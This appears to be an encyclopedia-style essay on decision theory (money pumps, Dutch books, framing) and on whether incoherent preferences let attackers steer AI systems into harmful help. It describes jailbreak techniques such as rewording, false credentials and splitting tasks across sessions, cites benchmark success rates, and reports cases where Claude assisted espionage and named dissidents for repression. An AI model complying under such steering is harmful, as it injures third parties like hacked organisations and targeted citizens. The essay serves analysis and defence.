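# Exploitability of Incoherent AI Systems by Malicious Third Parties

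## Preferences, coherence and money pumps

An agent's preferences are coherent when they satisfy certain consistency conditions, such as having no cycles and not changing with the description of the options. If its preferences violate these conditions, a trader can sometimes offer it a series of exchanges that it accepts one by one and that together guarantee it a loss. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump. The worry in AI safety is that a malicious third party might exploit a related weakness to steer a powerful system into harming people, by rewording a request, repeating it or approaching it in stages. The third party is someone other than the system's developer or the person it properly serves, and the system need not have harmful goals itself.

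### The consistency conditions

In the behavioural sense, which is the most useful for this topic, a person prefers tea to coffee if they are disposed to take the tea when both are on offer. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states, but economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgment that explains a person's choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), the standard statement of those arguments, takes something like a middle way, treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain order if one were to compare them. Preferences on this view are like the answers of a pocket calculator, which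 stores no list of sums but would display a definite result for any sum typed in. The behavioural sense is convenient for machines because anyone can record which of two options a system picks, over many trials, without first settling whether it makes judgments.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who would as soon have an apple as an orange satisfies the condition; someone who cannot compare the two does not. The difference looks slight, but Gustafsson gives a way to tell the cases apart. Attach a small cost to the apple, and the indifferent person takes the orange, while the person who could not compare them before still cannot. (If preferences are nothing more than choices, completeness comes free, because a person who has to choose always takes something.)

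Transitivity requires that someone who ranks tea at least as high as coffee, and coffee at least as high as water, also ranks tea at least as high as water.

Independence requires that an agent who prefers one prize to another also prefer a chance of the first to an equal chance of the second, if the two gambles are otherwise the same. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should prefer a ticket that wins the Rome trip if it rains tomorrow to one that wins the Oslo trip if it rains tomorrow. Many people break this condition when the sums are large. In an example that Gustafsson uses, a person prefers a certain $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, so as not to risk getting nothing, but also prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing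 mixed into each.

Invariance is the condition that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. For example, a patient who accepts an operation with a 90 per cent survival rate should accept one with a 10 per cent death rate. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, showed how easily people violate this condition. They asked 152 people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the 152, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 people faced the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first programme, and only 22 per cent chose it. Choosing differently when the same options are described differently is called framing dependence.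 It was as common among sophisticated respondents as among naive ones, and it persisted when the same people answered both questions within a few minutes. When they saw that their answers conflicted, they were puzzled, and wanted both to keep their answers and to be consistent.

The condition applies only to descriptions that the chooser would recognise as equivalent on seeing them side by side. A wording that adds information, such as who is asking for something and why, may present a different option, in which case choosing differently does not violate the condition.

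Framing dependence resembles a money pump in that it can leave people worse off by their own standards. Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to consider two decisions together. In the first, 84 per cent chose a sure gain of $240 over a one-in-four chance of winning $1,000. In the second, 87 per cent chose a three-in-four chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Combined, the two popular choices give a one-in-four chance of winning $240 and a three-in-four chance of losing $760. The two unpopular choices give a one-in-four chance of winning $250 and a three-in-four chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. Seventy-three per cent of respondents chose the worse combination and 3 per cent chose the better one. When a separate group of 86 people saw the totals already added up, all of them chose the better one.

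Kahneman and Tversky could think of only two ways to guarantee invariance. One is to convert every version of a problem into one standard form before anyone evaluates it. The other is to rank options by the average amount of money or number of lives. They thought this second method was clearly inadequate for financial choices and impossible to use where outcomes have no objective measure.

### What coherence amounts to

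The conditions matter to decision theorists because of what follows from them jointly. Add to completeness, transitivity and independence a more technical condition called continuity (roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed), and an agent's preferences fit a single numerical scale. There is then a function *u*, the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome *o*, and the agent ranks any gamble *X* by its expected utility:

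EU(*X*) = Σ *p*(*o*) · *u*(*o*)

Here *p*(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* under *X*, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The agent chooses as if it did this arithmetic, but it need not actually do it or know that the scale exists.

The preferences about the millions do not fit any such scale. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, preferring the sure million means that *u*($1M) is greater than half of *u*($3M). Preferring the one-in-three chance of three million means that a third of *u*($3M) is greater than two thirds of *u*($1M), so half of *u*($3M) is greater than *u*($1M), which contradicts the first inequality.

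Invariance is not among these axioms. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, observe that it is so basic that theorists build it into how they characterise the options and seldom state it as a testable assumption. A theorist who writes "the agent prefers A to B" has already assumed that A is the same thing under every description, which is a large assumption for an agent that takes in its options only as text.

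### The three-dollar cycle

Gustafsson introduces money pumps with a story set in 1955, adapted from an early paper. A dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, because the rank is higher and the pay only slightly lower, and prefers B to C for the same reason. But the candidate prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh the prestige. Each preference is reasonable by itself, but together they form a cycle, which violates transitivity.

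The candidate starts with A, and the dean charges one dollar for each exchange. (In Gustafsson's telling it is twenty.)

| Exchange | Why the candidate accepts | Contract held afterwards | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | A | $0 |
| A for C | Prefers C to A by more than a dollar | C | $1 |
| C for B | Prefers B to C by more than a dollar | B | $2 |
| B for A | Prefers A to B by more than a dollar | A | $3 |

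After three exchanges, the candidate holds the original contract and has lost three dollars. The candidate's preferences have not changed, so the dean can repeat the exchanges.

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off by its own preferences. The loss has to be judged by those preferences because losing money is not irrational in itself, and a candidate who did not care about money would be no worse off without it. Money stands in for something the agent would rather have more of. The pump also depends on two assumptions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out: the agent can trade the contracts in combination with money, and each preferred exchange is still worth some further payment, whatever the agent has already paid. A candidate who refused on principle to pay for any exchange would escape, though one might then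 ask in what sense that candidate preferred C to A.

The dean does not lie to the candidate, whereas a swindler who sells glass as diamonds profits from the buyer's ignorance. Being cheated by someone who knows more is no sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson requires that the agent in a money-pump argument know in advance what offers are coming and still pay for something it could have kept for free. A candidate who looked ahead would break off the dean's series after the first exchange, and Gustafsson replies with other series designed to catch such a candidate. Gustafsson aims to defend each condition of expected utility theory in this way, and finds the arguments compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but has only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity.

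A simple and sensible-looking scoring rule can produce the cyclic preferences that a money pump exploits. Suppose an agent scores options on three criteria and prefers whichever of two options does better on at least two of them. Let A rank first, third and second on the three criteria, B second, first and third, and C third, second and first. The agent then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

### Dutch books

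A money pump exploits an agent's preferences, and its counterpart for beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's stated probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a minimal example. An agent believes both a claim and its denial to degree 0.51. It therefore considers 51 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is false. A bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.02. The bookmaker doesn't need to know whether the claim is true, because exactly one ticket will pay and the agent will lose two cents either way.

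If the odds at which an agent will bet violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side (*Dutch Book Arguments*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955, showing that no such set exists if the odds obey the axioms, given suitable limits on the bets. The theorem does not imply that an incoherent agent will lose anything. The agent can decline to bet, and a careless bookmaker might even take the wrong side and hand the agent a sure gain. To exploit the incoherence, someone must find the right bets and want to use them.

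### How a language model answers

The AI systems that raise these questions today are mostly large language models or programs built around one. When a user types a prompt, it becomes part of the model's context, which is all the text available to the model when it answers. The context also includes the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents or web pages added along the way. From this text the model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, unless the operator sets the software to always take the most likely continuation. A new conversation normally starts with a new context that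 contains nothing from the previous one.

Developers first train a model to predict a large amount of text, then train it further to be useful. The later training includes refusal training, in which the developer supplies harmful requests and adjusts the model so that it is likely to refuse them. This adjustment changes the same numerical weights that produce all the model's other answers. Many developers also put separate filters around the model, but the refusal itself is a tendency that is stronger in some contexts than in others, and a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 still succeeds once. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in fiction, and others spread it over several turns.

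The behavioural sense of preference applies fairly easily to such a system. An experimenter can offer a model pairs of options many times, count how often it picks each option, and check the counts for cycles. The experimenter can also reword the options and see whether the counts change. A model also chooses between answering a request and declining it, so a model that declines a request in one wording and fulfils an equivalent one in another shows framing dependence, as the respondents did with the 600 lives.

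A money pump and a jailbreak, however, harm different parties. In the dean's office example, only the candidate who goes round the cycle loses money, and this counts as a loss only by the candidate's own preferences. When someone gets a language model to help attack a hospital's computers, the model is no worse off by any standard of its own, and the people harmed took no part in the exchange. It is therefore unclear how the harm a money pump does to an agent with incoherent preferences relates to harm to anyone else.

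## From money pumps to misuse: the argument and its premises

An argument from incoherence to misuse has to connect a flaw in a system's preferences with harm to somebody else. In its simplest form it has five premises:

1. Powerful AI systems have incoherent preferences.
2. Because of this incoherence, a system that refuses a harmful request when someone puts it plainly will give a different answer to some other wording, order or number of requests for the same thing.
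3. An attacker can find that wording, order or number.
4. The different answer can harm other people, and not only cost the system something.
5. Good intentions on average do not prevent this.

The conclusion is that incoherence adds to the risk of misuse.

The argument is about benign systems, which have no harmful aims of their own and refuse plainly stated harmful requests. A system is steerable if an attacker can get it to do something it would refuse if asked plainly. Jailbreaks show that many benign systems are steerable. It is less clear how much of this comes from incoherence in the decision theorist's sense and how much from other causes, such as lies the system cannot check.

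### What each premise has to establish

If premise 1 means only that a system has an inconsistent preference somewhere, almost nobody would deny it, since the same is true of people. But premise 2 does not follow from so weak a claim. A system might rank three hotels in a cycle, so that a travel agent could pump it for money, and still refuse to help poison anyone, however the request is worded. Incoherence matters for misuse only if it affects whether the system refuses a harmful request. Framing dependence can affect this, and so can order dependence, which is choosing differently according to the order in which the same requests arrive.

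Premise 2 becomes true by definition if a system counts as incoherent only when its refusals vary with wording, order or repetition. Premise 1 then becomes a claim about harmful requests in particular, and it needs its own evidence, because experiments that find preference cycles among gambles or consumer goods then give it little support.

The argument needs premise 3 because an inconsistency does no damage if nobody finds it. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) argues that a money pump requires an exploiter who knows the agent's preferences, wants to take advantage of them and has the means to do so. If an AI system has exploitable preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit from them. These conditions are much easier to meet when the target is a language model on the internet. The attacker needs only text and doesn't have to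 know the system's preferences beforehand, because they can try a wording and see whether it works. An attacker can also download an open model, search it for weaknesses in private and then try the results on better-protected systems, a worry raised in AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025).

Premise 4 is hard to doubt once a system controls anything important. In an invented example from AI Frontiers, attackers send carefully constructed prompts to an AI system that runs a regional power grid. A transformer explodes, surgeons lose power during operations, and a packed train stops in a tunnel. The engineers find no break-in, because the system "had done exactly what it was told".

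Premise 5 turns on the difference between an average and a worst case. Suppose a system refuses a certain request 99 times in 100, and an attacker sends the request 100 times in separate conversations. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker can usually beat this average by sending only the wordings that seem most likely to work, since the average covers whatever wordings ordinary users choose. But an operator who notices the first dozen attempts may close the account, so the premise is weaker to the extent that operators notice.

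### What carries over from the money pump

The main similarity between the attacker and the dean with the three contracts is that both choose the offers. A candidate with cyclic preferences who was offered the same contracts in a random order might never complete the cycle. Bales observes that an agent can lose through its inconsistencies even without an exploiter, if events happen to go badly, but that this justifies guarding only against sequences likely to arise naturally. An adversary could target any exploitable preference. This also supports premise 5, because it explains why a system can serve millions of ordinary users well and still fail against one person who is looking for a weakness.

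The certainty of loss in a money pump does not extend to misuse. The dean can work out from the candidate's preferences that three exchanges will yield three dollars, but an attacker has no similar way to calculate that a jailbreak will work, or that the answer will be useful if it does.

The system is not the victim either. A system with framing dependence ranks the same outcome differently under different descriptions, so when a benign system helps to attack a hospital, the outcome is a loss by only one of its two rankings. It would have refused if the attacker had asked plainly, but it chose to help under the description the attacker used. To call the first ranking the system's real preference, one needs a reason to trust its answer to the plain wording more than its answer to the attacker's wording.

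Gustafsson's victims also know which offers are coming, whereas attackers seldom tell a language model what they will ask next. A system that grants one request without information about the next one, or about how the attacker intends to use the answer, may have nothing wrong with its preferences.

### Narrow and broad exploitation

Bales examines the claim that very capable AI systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit them. The claim uses "exploit" in a narrow sense, in which an agent is exploitable if the formal structure of its preferences would lead it through a series of decisions to a guaranteed loss. Bales distinguishes this from ordinary exploitation, most of which works by other means. Exploitative employers rely on economic power, and sometimes on violence. Fraudsters supply false information, investors profit from knowing the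 market better than the people they trade with, and states threaten military action.

An agent can satisfy every condition of expected utility theory and still be exploited. As Bales puts it, "there's no safety in axiom satisfaction". Someone can lie to a perfectly coherent system, threaten it, or tell it that a hostage will die unless it helps. The hostage tactic might work especially well on a system that cares whether hostages live.

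This affects the misuse argument's conclusion as well as its premises. Incoherence adds to the risk only if it lets through some attacks that would otherwise have failed and that the attacker could not have replaced with a lie that took about the same effort. Bales thinks immunity to money pumps keeps some value despite such substitution, as long as somebody might really attempt the exploitation and might not turn to another method when it fails. By the same reasoning, a system that gave consistent answers would stop attackers whose only method was rewording a request.

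### Four cases and a test

To test whether incoherence is responsible for a given misuse, one can imagine the system choosing again with every relevant fact the attacker had and with all the requests in view, including the plain version it would refuse. If it would still help, the harm comes from its preferences. If it would refuse but needed new facts to do so, the attacker exploited its ignorance. If it already had the facts and only needed to see the requests together, the attacker exploited its incoherence.

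| Case | What the attacker does | What the system would do with the facts and all requests in view | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded request | Describes the same task in milder terms | Refuse, without any new facts | Incoherence |
| False credential | Lies about who is asking and why | Refuse, once it knows the truth | Ignorance |
| Split task | Sends each part in a separate session | Refuse, once it knows of the other parts | Mostly ignorance |
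| System that helps anyone | Asks plainly | Help | Its preferences |

Real rewordings are rarely as clean as the one in the table. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, describes one that comes close. A Russian-speaking operator who was running propaganda through a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and kept the scoring. If the earlier exchange was still in Claude's context, the model had all the facts and only the new label changed its response, which is framing dependence. If the operator had started a new conversation, Claude did not know what the label stood for. Anthropic does not say which happened.

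Other rewordings change the request itself. The same operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator switched to stories with anonymous sources. Because these are different products, a coherent system could refuse the first request and fulfill the second.

The comparison can also favour the attacker. A system might refuse to explain how to "kill" a computer process, then answer both versions when given the same question with "stop" instead. Its preferences were incoherent, but the mistake was the refusal. Correcting incoherence can therefore produce more refusals or fewer.

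The false credential shows most clearly how a coherent system can go wrong. Suppose that someone claims to be a security tester and asks for help breaking into a network. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, *b* the value of helping a genuine tester, and *h* the harm of helping an impostor, and count a refusal as zero. A system that maximises expected utility will help if

*p* · *b* − (1 − *p*) · *h* > 0

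which is the same as *p* > *h* / (*b* + *h*). If the harm is 99 times as large as the benefit, the system should help only when it is more than 99 per cent sure. An attacker who can forge good enough evidence to push *p* over that threshold will get the help. The system has violated no condition of coherence, and a perfectly coherent system would make the same mistake every time. What it lacks is a way to check.

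Still, a claimed credential is weak evidence, because anyone can type one. If it is enough to turn a refusal into help, the system may be assigning the claim far too high a probability, which is a fault in its beliefs. Or it may be responding to the wording of the request, in which case a false credential works much like milder phrasing. To tell which, one would have to ask the system for the probability that the claim is true, and then check whether its choices fit the answer.

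The split task is harder to classify, because the information the system lacks is the other requests themselves. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates conversations in which a single message is harmful from those in which the harm follows only from several messages together. If an attacker sends messages of the second kind to separate sessions, no session contains the harm. The model is then like a chain of hardware shops whose clerks never speak to one another, where each clerk sells one ordinary item but would have refused to sell the whole list. Whether the sessions are regarded as a single agent with no memory or as many agents with the same preferences, no agent has made inconsistent choices on the same information.

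The method works well against systems that reliably refuse plain requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) collected fifty multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weaker models get wrong. They had a weak model that seldom refuses requests split each question into innocent-looking parts, put the parts to a stronger model and assemble an answer from the replies. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1 per cent of the questions correctly, because it refused almost all of them. When the questions were split, between 45 and 51 per cent of the answers were correct, depending on how well the weak model split them. The gain is smaller than these numbers suggest, since the weak model could get some answers right by guessing. Brown and colleagues therefore measure "uplift", the difference between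 the attack's success rate and that of the weak model working alone.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, came close to running this test. They took two harmful projects, a petrol bomb and a kit for stealing passwords by email, and had an expert divide each into parts. They then gave the parts to nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in three ways: all in one prompt, one after another in a single conversation, and each in a fresh session. They ran every combination 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. An attempt counted as a success if the combined results contained at least half of the components on a checklist.

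| How the models received the parts | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All in one prompt | 18.7% |
| One after another in one conversation | 26% |
| Each in a separate session | 37.4% |

Among the attempts that failed, refusals were also less common when the parts went to separate sessions, so the higher success rate there was not only due to the models doing better work on small pieces. Not seeing the parts together seems to explain about half of that success rate. The other half remains when the models see the whole list at once, so it must have another explanation. The attack also succeeded more often when the parts were spread over one conversation than when they came in a single prompt, even though the model has every part in its context by the last turn. Order dependence may account for some of this gap, although the model also gave its earlier answers before it had seen the later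 requests. Results varied widely between models, and for two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

If a model can be exploited because it lacks information, the remedy is to supply that information. Isak and Dressman propose recording the dangerous components each user has obtained across all sessions and flagging anyone who has collected a set share of a known attack. This would not change the model's preferences. A system with framing dependence would need a different remedy, because it already has the information but responds to it inconsistently.

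The last case requires no trick. A system that assigns some value to every request it completes and none to the people affected can satisfy all the conditions of expected utility theory, and it will help anyone. It isn't steerable, because there is nothing it would refuse if asked plainly. Some real models come close to this. Brown and colleagues used several "helpful-only" models, which answer harmful questions, to check that the questions in their collection had answers. According to AI Frontiers, researchers stripped the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 models for $200 shortly after their release in 2023. Removing safeguards may well make a model more coherent, since it no longer refuses a request in one wording and grants it in another.

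Such models are also easy to substitute for one that refuses. Anthropic found this on a platform for virologists, some of whom were doing work that could make a virus more dangerous. The developer had set up the platform to use other companies' more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse, so the developer did not need to look for a wording that Claude would accept.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

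In the best-known documented case, the attackers combined a false credential with a split task. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write programs and run commands, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from reconnaissance to a break-in.

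The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it to test defences. Their software also divided the operation into small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues methods of attack, lists both in its entry on the campaign. On this account, the attackers took advantage of Claude's ignorance. Claude would presumably have refused if it had known the truth and seen the whole plan, and making its preferences more coherent would not have given it that information.

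Some details in Anthropic's account fit this explanation less well. Claude kept track of the operations over several days, so that work could resume where it stopped. It tried stolen passwords on one internal system after another. Against one technology company, it created a hidden account for later access and sorted the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Professional testers do some of these things with a client's permission, but it is hard to see why testing a client's defences would require sorting its data this way.

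There are three possible explanations for Claude's compliance, and only the third involves incoherent preferences. First, perhaps no single session contained enough information to reveal the operation, since the attackers' software passed results between sessions and decided what each one received. Second, Claude may have had the evidence in its context but failed to conclude that the cover story was false, which would be an error of belief. Third, its willingness may have depended on the label, so that, given the same facts, it would do as "defensive testing" what it would refuse to do as espionage.

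One could tell deception from incoherence by showing the model the records from a single session and the cover story, and asking whether they were consistent with an authorised test. If it said they were not, but still carried on when simply given the next task, its choices would depend on how the matter came up. Anthropic reports no such trial. On the published facts, the lie and the splitting of tasks are enough to explain how the operators got started, and incoherence is at most part of why Claude continued. The operators had no guaranteed profit either, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work and discoveries that were already public.

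Incoherence better explains some of the cases Anthropic published in 2026. In one, a user connected with Chinese policing asked for a weekly report for use in suppressing dissent, and Claude refused. The user tried again with a different prompt, and Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive interviews and close monitoring. The output contained the names and measures, so it is difficult to argue that Claude lacked information about what it was helping with. It is not public how far the new prompt changed the stated purpose, and if the user gave a false but innocent one, this was partly a case of deception. In a related operation, a local state security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad over many sessions. Claude had not refused earlier, so neither rewording nor incoherence is needed to explain why it complied.

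## Whether incoherent preferences make an agent exploitable

An agent with cyclic preferences may be able to escape exploitation even when someone offers it the trades needed to exploit it. It could look ahead and decline offers that lead to a loss, or make a plan at the start and keep to it. It could also refuse any trade that its earlier choices have made a bad one. If none of these worked, it could stop trading after the first loss. If one of these strategies always worked, incoherence would not make an agent exploitable even in the narrow sense, and decision theory would offer little support for the misuse argument.

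Gustafsson defends the view that preferences are irrational if there is some possible situation, even one that never arises, in which they force the agent to do something irrational. An example is knowingly paying for what it could have kept for free. Someone who runs an AI system has a more practical concern, which is whether the system will lose anything to the people it actually meets. A way of avoiding exploitation can therefore protect an agent's money even if it doesn't show that the agent is rational.

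### Looking ahead

The job candidate prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but will stop after the first exchange if they know all the offers the dean plans to make. By reasoning back from the last offer, a method called backward induction, they can see that accepting the second offer leads to A at a total cost of three dollars, while refusing it leaves them with C, which they prefer to A, for one dollar.

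Gustafsson's reply is to change the offers. In a scheme called the Upfront Money Pump, the dean begins by asking for a dollar to end the meeting, and every acceptance ends it:

```
The candidate holds A
├─ Offer 1: pay $1 and stop ───────→ A, less $1
└─ refuse
   ├─ Offer 2: exchange A for B ───→ B
   └─ refuse
      ├─ Offer 3: exchange A for C → C
      └─ refuse ───────────────────→ A
```

At the third offer, the candidate would take C. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C, so the candidate, who prefers B to C, would take B. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. The candidate prefers A to B by more than a dollar and so pays the dollar, although refusing all three offers would have kept A for free. Foresight causes this loss, because a short-sighted candidate would see no reason to pay for a contract already in hand, would turn down B, and would end up with C at no cost.

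*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) describes another scheme that works on people who look ahead. The dean makes an offer in each of three rounds and, if the candidate refuses, repeats it in the next round. In the last round the candidate will accept whatever exchange is available, because nothing comes after it, and the candidate will also accept in the second round. A candidate who accepts the first offer will therefore make all three exchanges and end up with A, three dollars poorer, while one who refuses it will make two and end up with B, two dollars poorer. The candidate prefers the first outcome and so knowingly pays the three dollars.

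This scheme depends on the disputed assumption that the candidate would still trust themselves to choose rationally after making an irrational choice. The upfront scheme doesn't need this assumption, because each choice that backward induction recommends ends the series.

Walking away after the first loss helps against an exploiter who takes a dollar at a time, but not against one who takes a large sum at once. Gustafsson extends the upfront scheme so that the candidate makes a single payment of more than $1,000,000. The extension works as long as the candidate's preferences stay the same when every option improves by a penny. An agent that stops dealing with each trader after one loss can also keep losing to new traders, unless it tracks its total holdings as well as its dealings with each trader.

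### Keeping to a plan

The candidate could decide at the outset to refuse all three of the dean's upfront offers and then follow that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. This means turning down C at the third offer despite preferring C to A.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of the idea and rejects them all. Acting against a preference is irrational, because the preference is supposed to take into account everything the candidate cares about. The plan had a purpose at the first offer, when following it would lead to A instead of B, but by the third offer B is no longer available and the plan no longer serves that purpose. If adopting the plan changes the candidate's preferences so that A now ranks above C, the candidate escapes by giving up the cycle, which is the change the money-pump argument supports. And if the plan removes the candidate's ability to accept later offers,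 then making it is an extra option that was not in the original tree, and one can imagine a case in which that option is not worth taking.

In a subtler version of this escape, the candidate cares about keeping to plans for its own sake, so the last choice is between "A, as planned" and "C, breaking the plan". Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this, much as it is irrational to finish a bad meal because one has paid for it. This restricts what an agent may value, which Gustafsson acknowledges goes beyond purely formal decision theory, and someone who rejects the restriction can still use the escape.

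These replies do little to show that an engineer could not build a machine that keeps to its plans. A program that turns down C because it earlier recorded the instruction "refuse everything" keeps its dollar, whether or not its reasons are good. But it must still have that record when the third offer comes.

### Refusing what earlier choices have made bad

An agent with incomplete preferences can end up worse off without making any trade that goes against its preferences. Suppose it prefers a fresh apple to a slightly bruised one but cannot compare either with an orange. It may swap a fresh apple for an orange, then the orange for a bruised apple. An exploiter cannot rely on this scheme to make money, because the agent may just as well keep the orange, and then the exploiter has only swapped one fruit for another. Gustafsson calls such schemes non-forcing.

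The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent can rule out even this possibility of loss by refusing any option that it ranks below something it has already turned down. Having given up the fresh apple, it declines the bruised one. Thornley also shows that this rule never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C, and has passed up A to reach a choice between B and C. The rule forbids B, so the agent must take C, even though it prefers B. But by transitivity it also prefers A to C. Both options are therefore worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have passed up A to reach them.

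Gustafsson proposes a scheme meant to force the loss. The agent holds an apple and may pay one cent to end the trading and keep it. If it refuses, it may pay two cents to do the same. If it refuses again, it may take an orange. If it turns that down too, it must choose between keeping the apple and taking an orange less one cent. A cautious agent will take the orange at the third offer, since continuing might leave it with the orange less one cent. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between the apple less two cents and the orange. It cannot compare these, so it might pay the two cents. To avoid that risk, it pays one cent at the start.

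Thornley's rule stops this reasoning. An agent that has turned down the orange will not later accept the orange less a cent, and one that has refused to pay one cent will not pay two. Gustafsson accepts that a very similar policy, keeping to one's plan unless one prefers to depart from it, would block the argument if rationality required it. But Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan at the last offer, when the earlier options are gone and the agent prefers neither of those that remain. Gustafsson may be right about that, but Thornley's claim is about how advanced artificial agents will behave. On that question Thornley has the stronger argument, because designers have reason to build in a rule that prevents losses without making the agent worse off.

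Thornley's rule works less well for agents with cyclic preferences. In the dean's upfront scheme, a candidate following it would refuse C, because they have already turned down B and prefer B to C. The candidate would keep A without paying, but only by acting against their preference for C over A. For such agents, the rule becomes a form of resolute choice and faces the same objections.

### Exploiters who compete

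*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves that in a competitive market, where several traders want to exploit the same person, no consumer goes through a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with. The result holds for a wide range of preferences that are inconsistent over time, and for any beliefs consumers have about their own future behaviour.

Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example with a consumer who has 3, 2 and 1 units to consume on three successive days. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts, the consumer's aim on the first day is to maximise

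ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃)

so that each later day counts half as much as today. The consumer expects to treat the second and third days equally when the second day comes. In fact the second day will then be "today", and the third will again count half as much.

| | One trader without rivals | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
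| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

The trader without rivals first sells the consumer an even split of the last two days, then sells them an uneven one in its place, and the consumer ends up with less on every day. Competing traders undercut one another until the two trades cancel out. A consumer who foresaw the change of mind would be safe even from the single trader. Yariv and Laibson (2004), in an earlier version of the theorem paper, add that when trading is costly, such losses are plausible only for people who mispredict their own behaviour.

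The protection has limits. Laibson gives a second consumer 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units over three days, and shows that free trade in a competitive market changes this to 3, 2 and 1. On each of the three days, the consumer considers the new allocation worse than the original. Nobody has pumped this consumer, since the total is the same, but trade has still done harm. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka describe lenders who make no profit overall but still offer contracts that exploit their borrowers. Each contract has a quick repayment option that the borrower expects to use and a slower, more expensive one that the borrower actually uses. Borrowers who even slightly underestimate their impatience borrow too much.

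Exploitation can also happen through a market. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, consider people who buy a lottery whenever someone they observe has bought it and done well. They show that traders can exploit such buyers by speculating in an asset with no intrinsic value.

Competition may protect an AI system that buys and sells on its own account, if there are many traders and it can compare their offers, but it does not protect the victims of misuse. Traders who want a consumer's business have to offer better terms than their rivals, and the consumer benefits. Two attackers who both want a model's help to break into a hospital's computers have no reason to outbid each other, and the hospital would get nothing if they did, so competition is no reason to expect fewer harmful answers.

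### Deciding one issue at a time

Rabinowicz observes that money pumps and Dutch books all depend on the victim being "disunified", meaning that it decides each issue separately when it could decide them all together. If the candidate had to choose at the outset among complete sequences of trades, it would never choose three paid exchanges that lead back to A, even with cyclic preferences, because refusing all three gives the same contract for free. Similarly, someone who added up the payoffs from a whole set of losing bets would not buy the set. The exception is a single bet that is bad by itself, such as paying $1.10 for a ticket that is certain to pay $1, but accepting such a bet requires either a failure of logic or an indifference to losing money.

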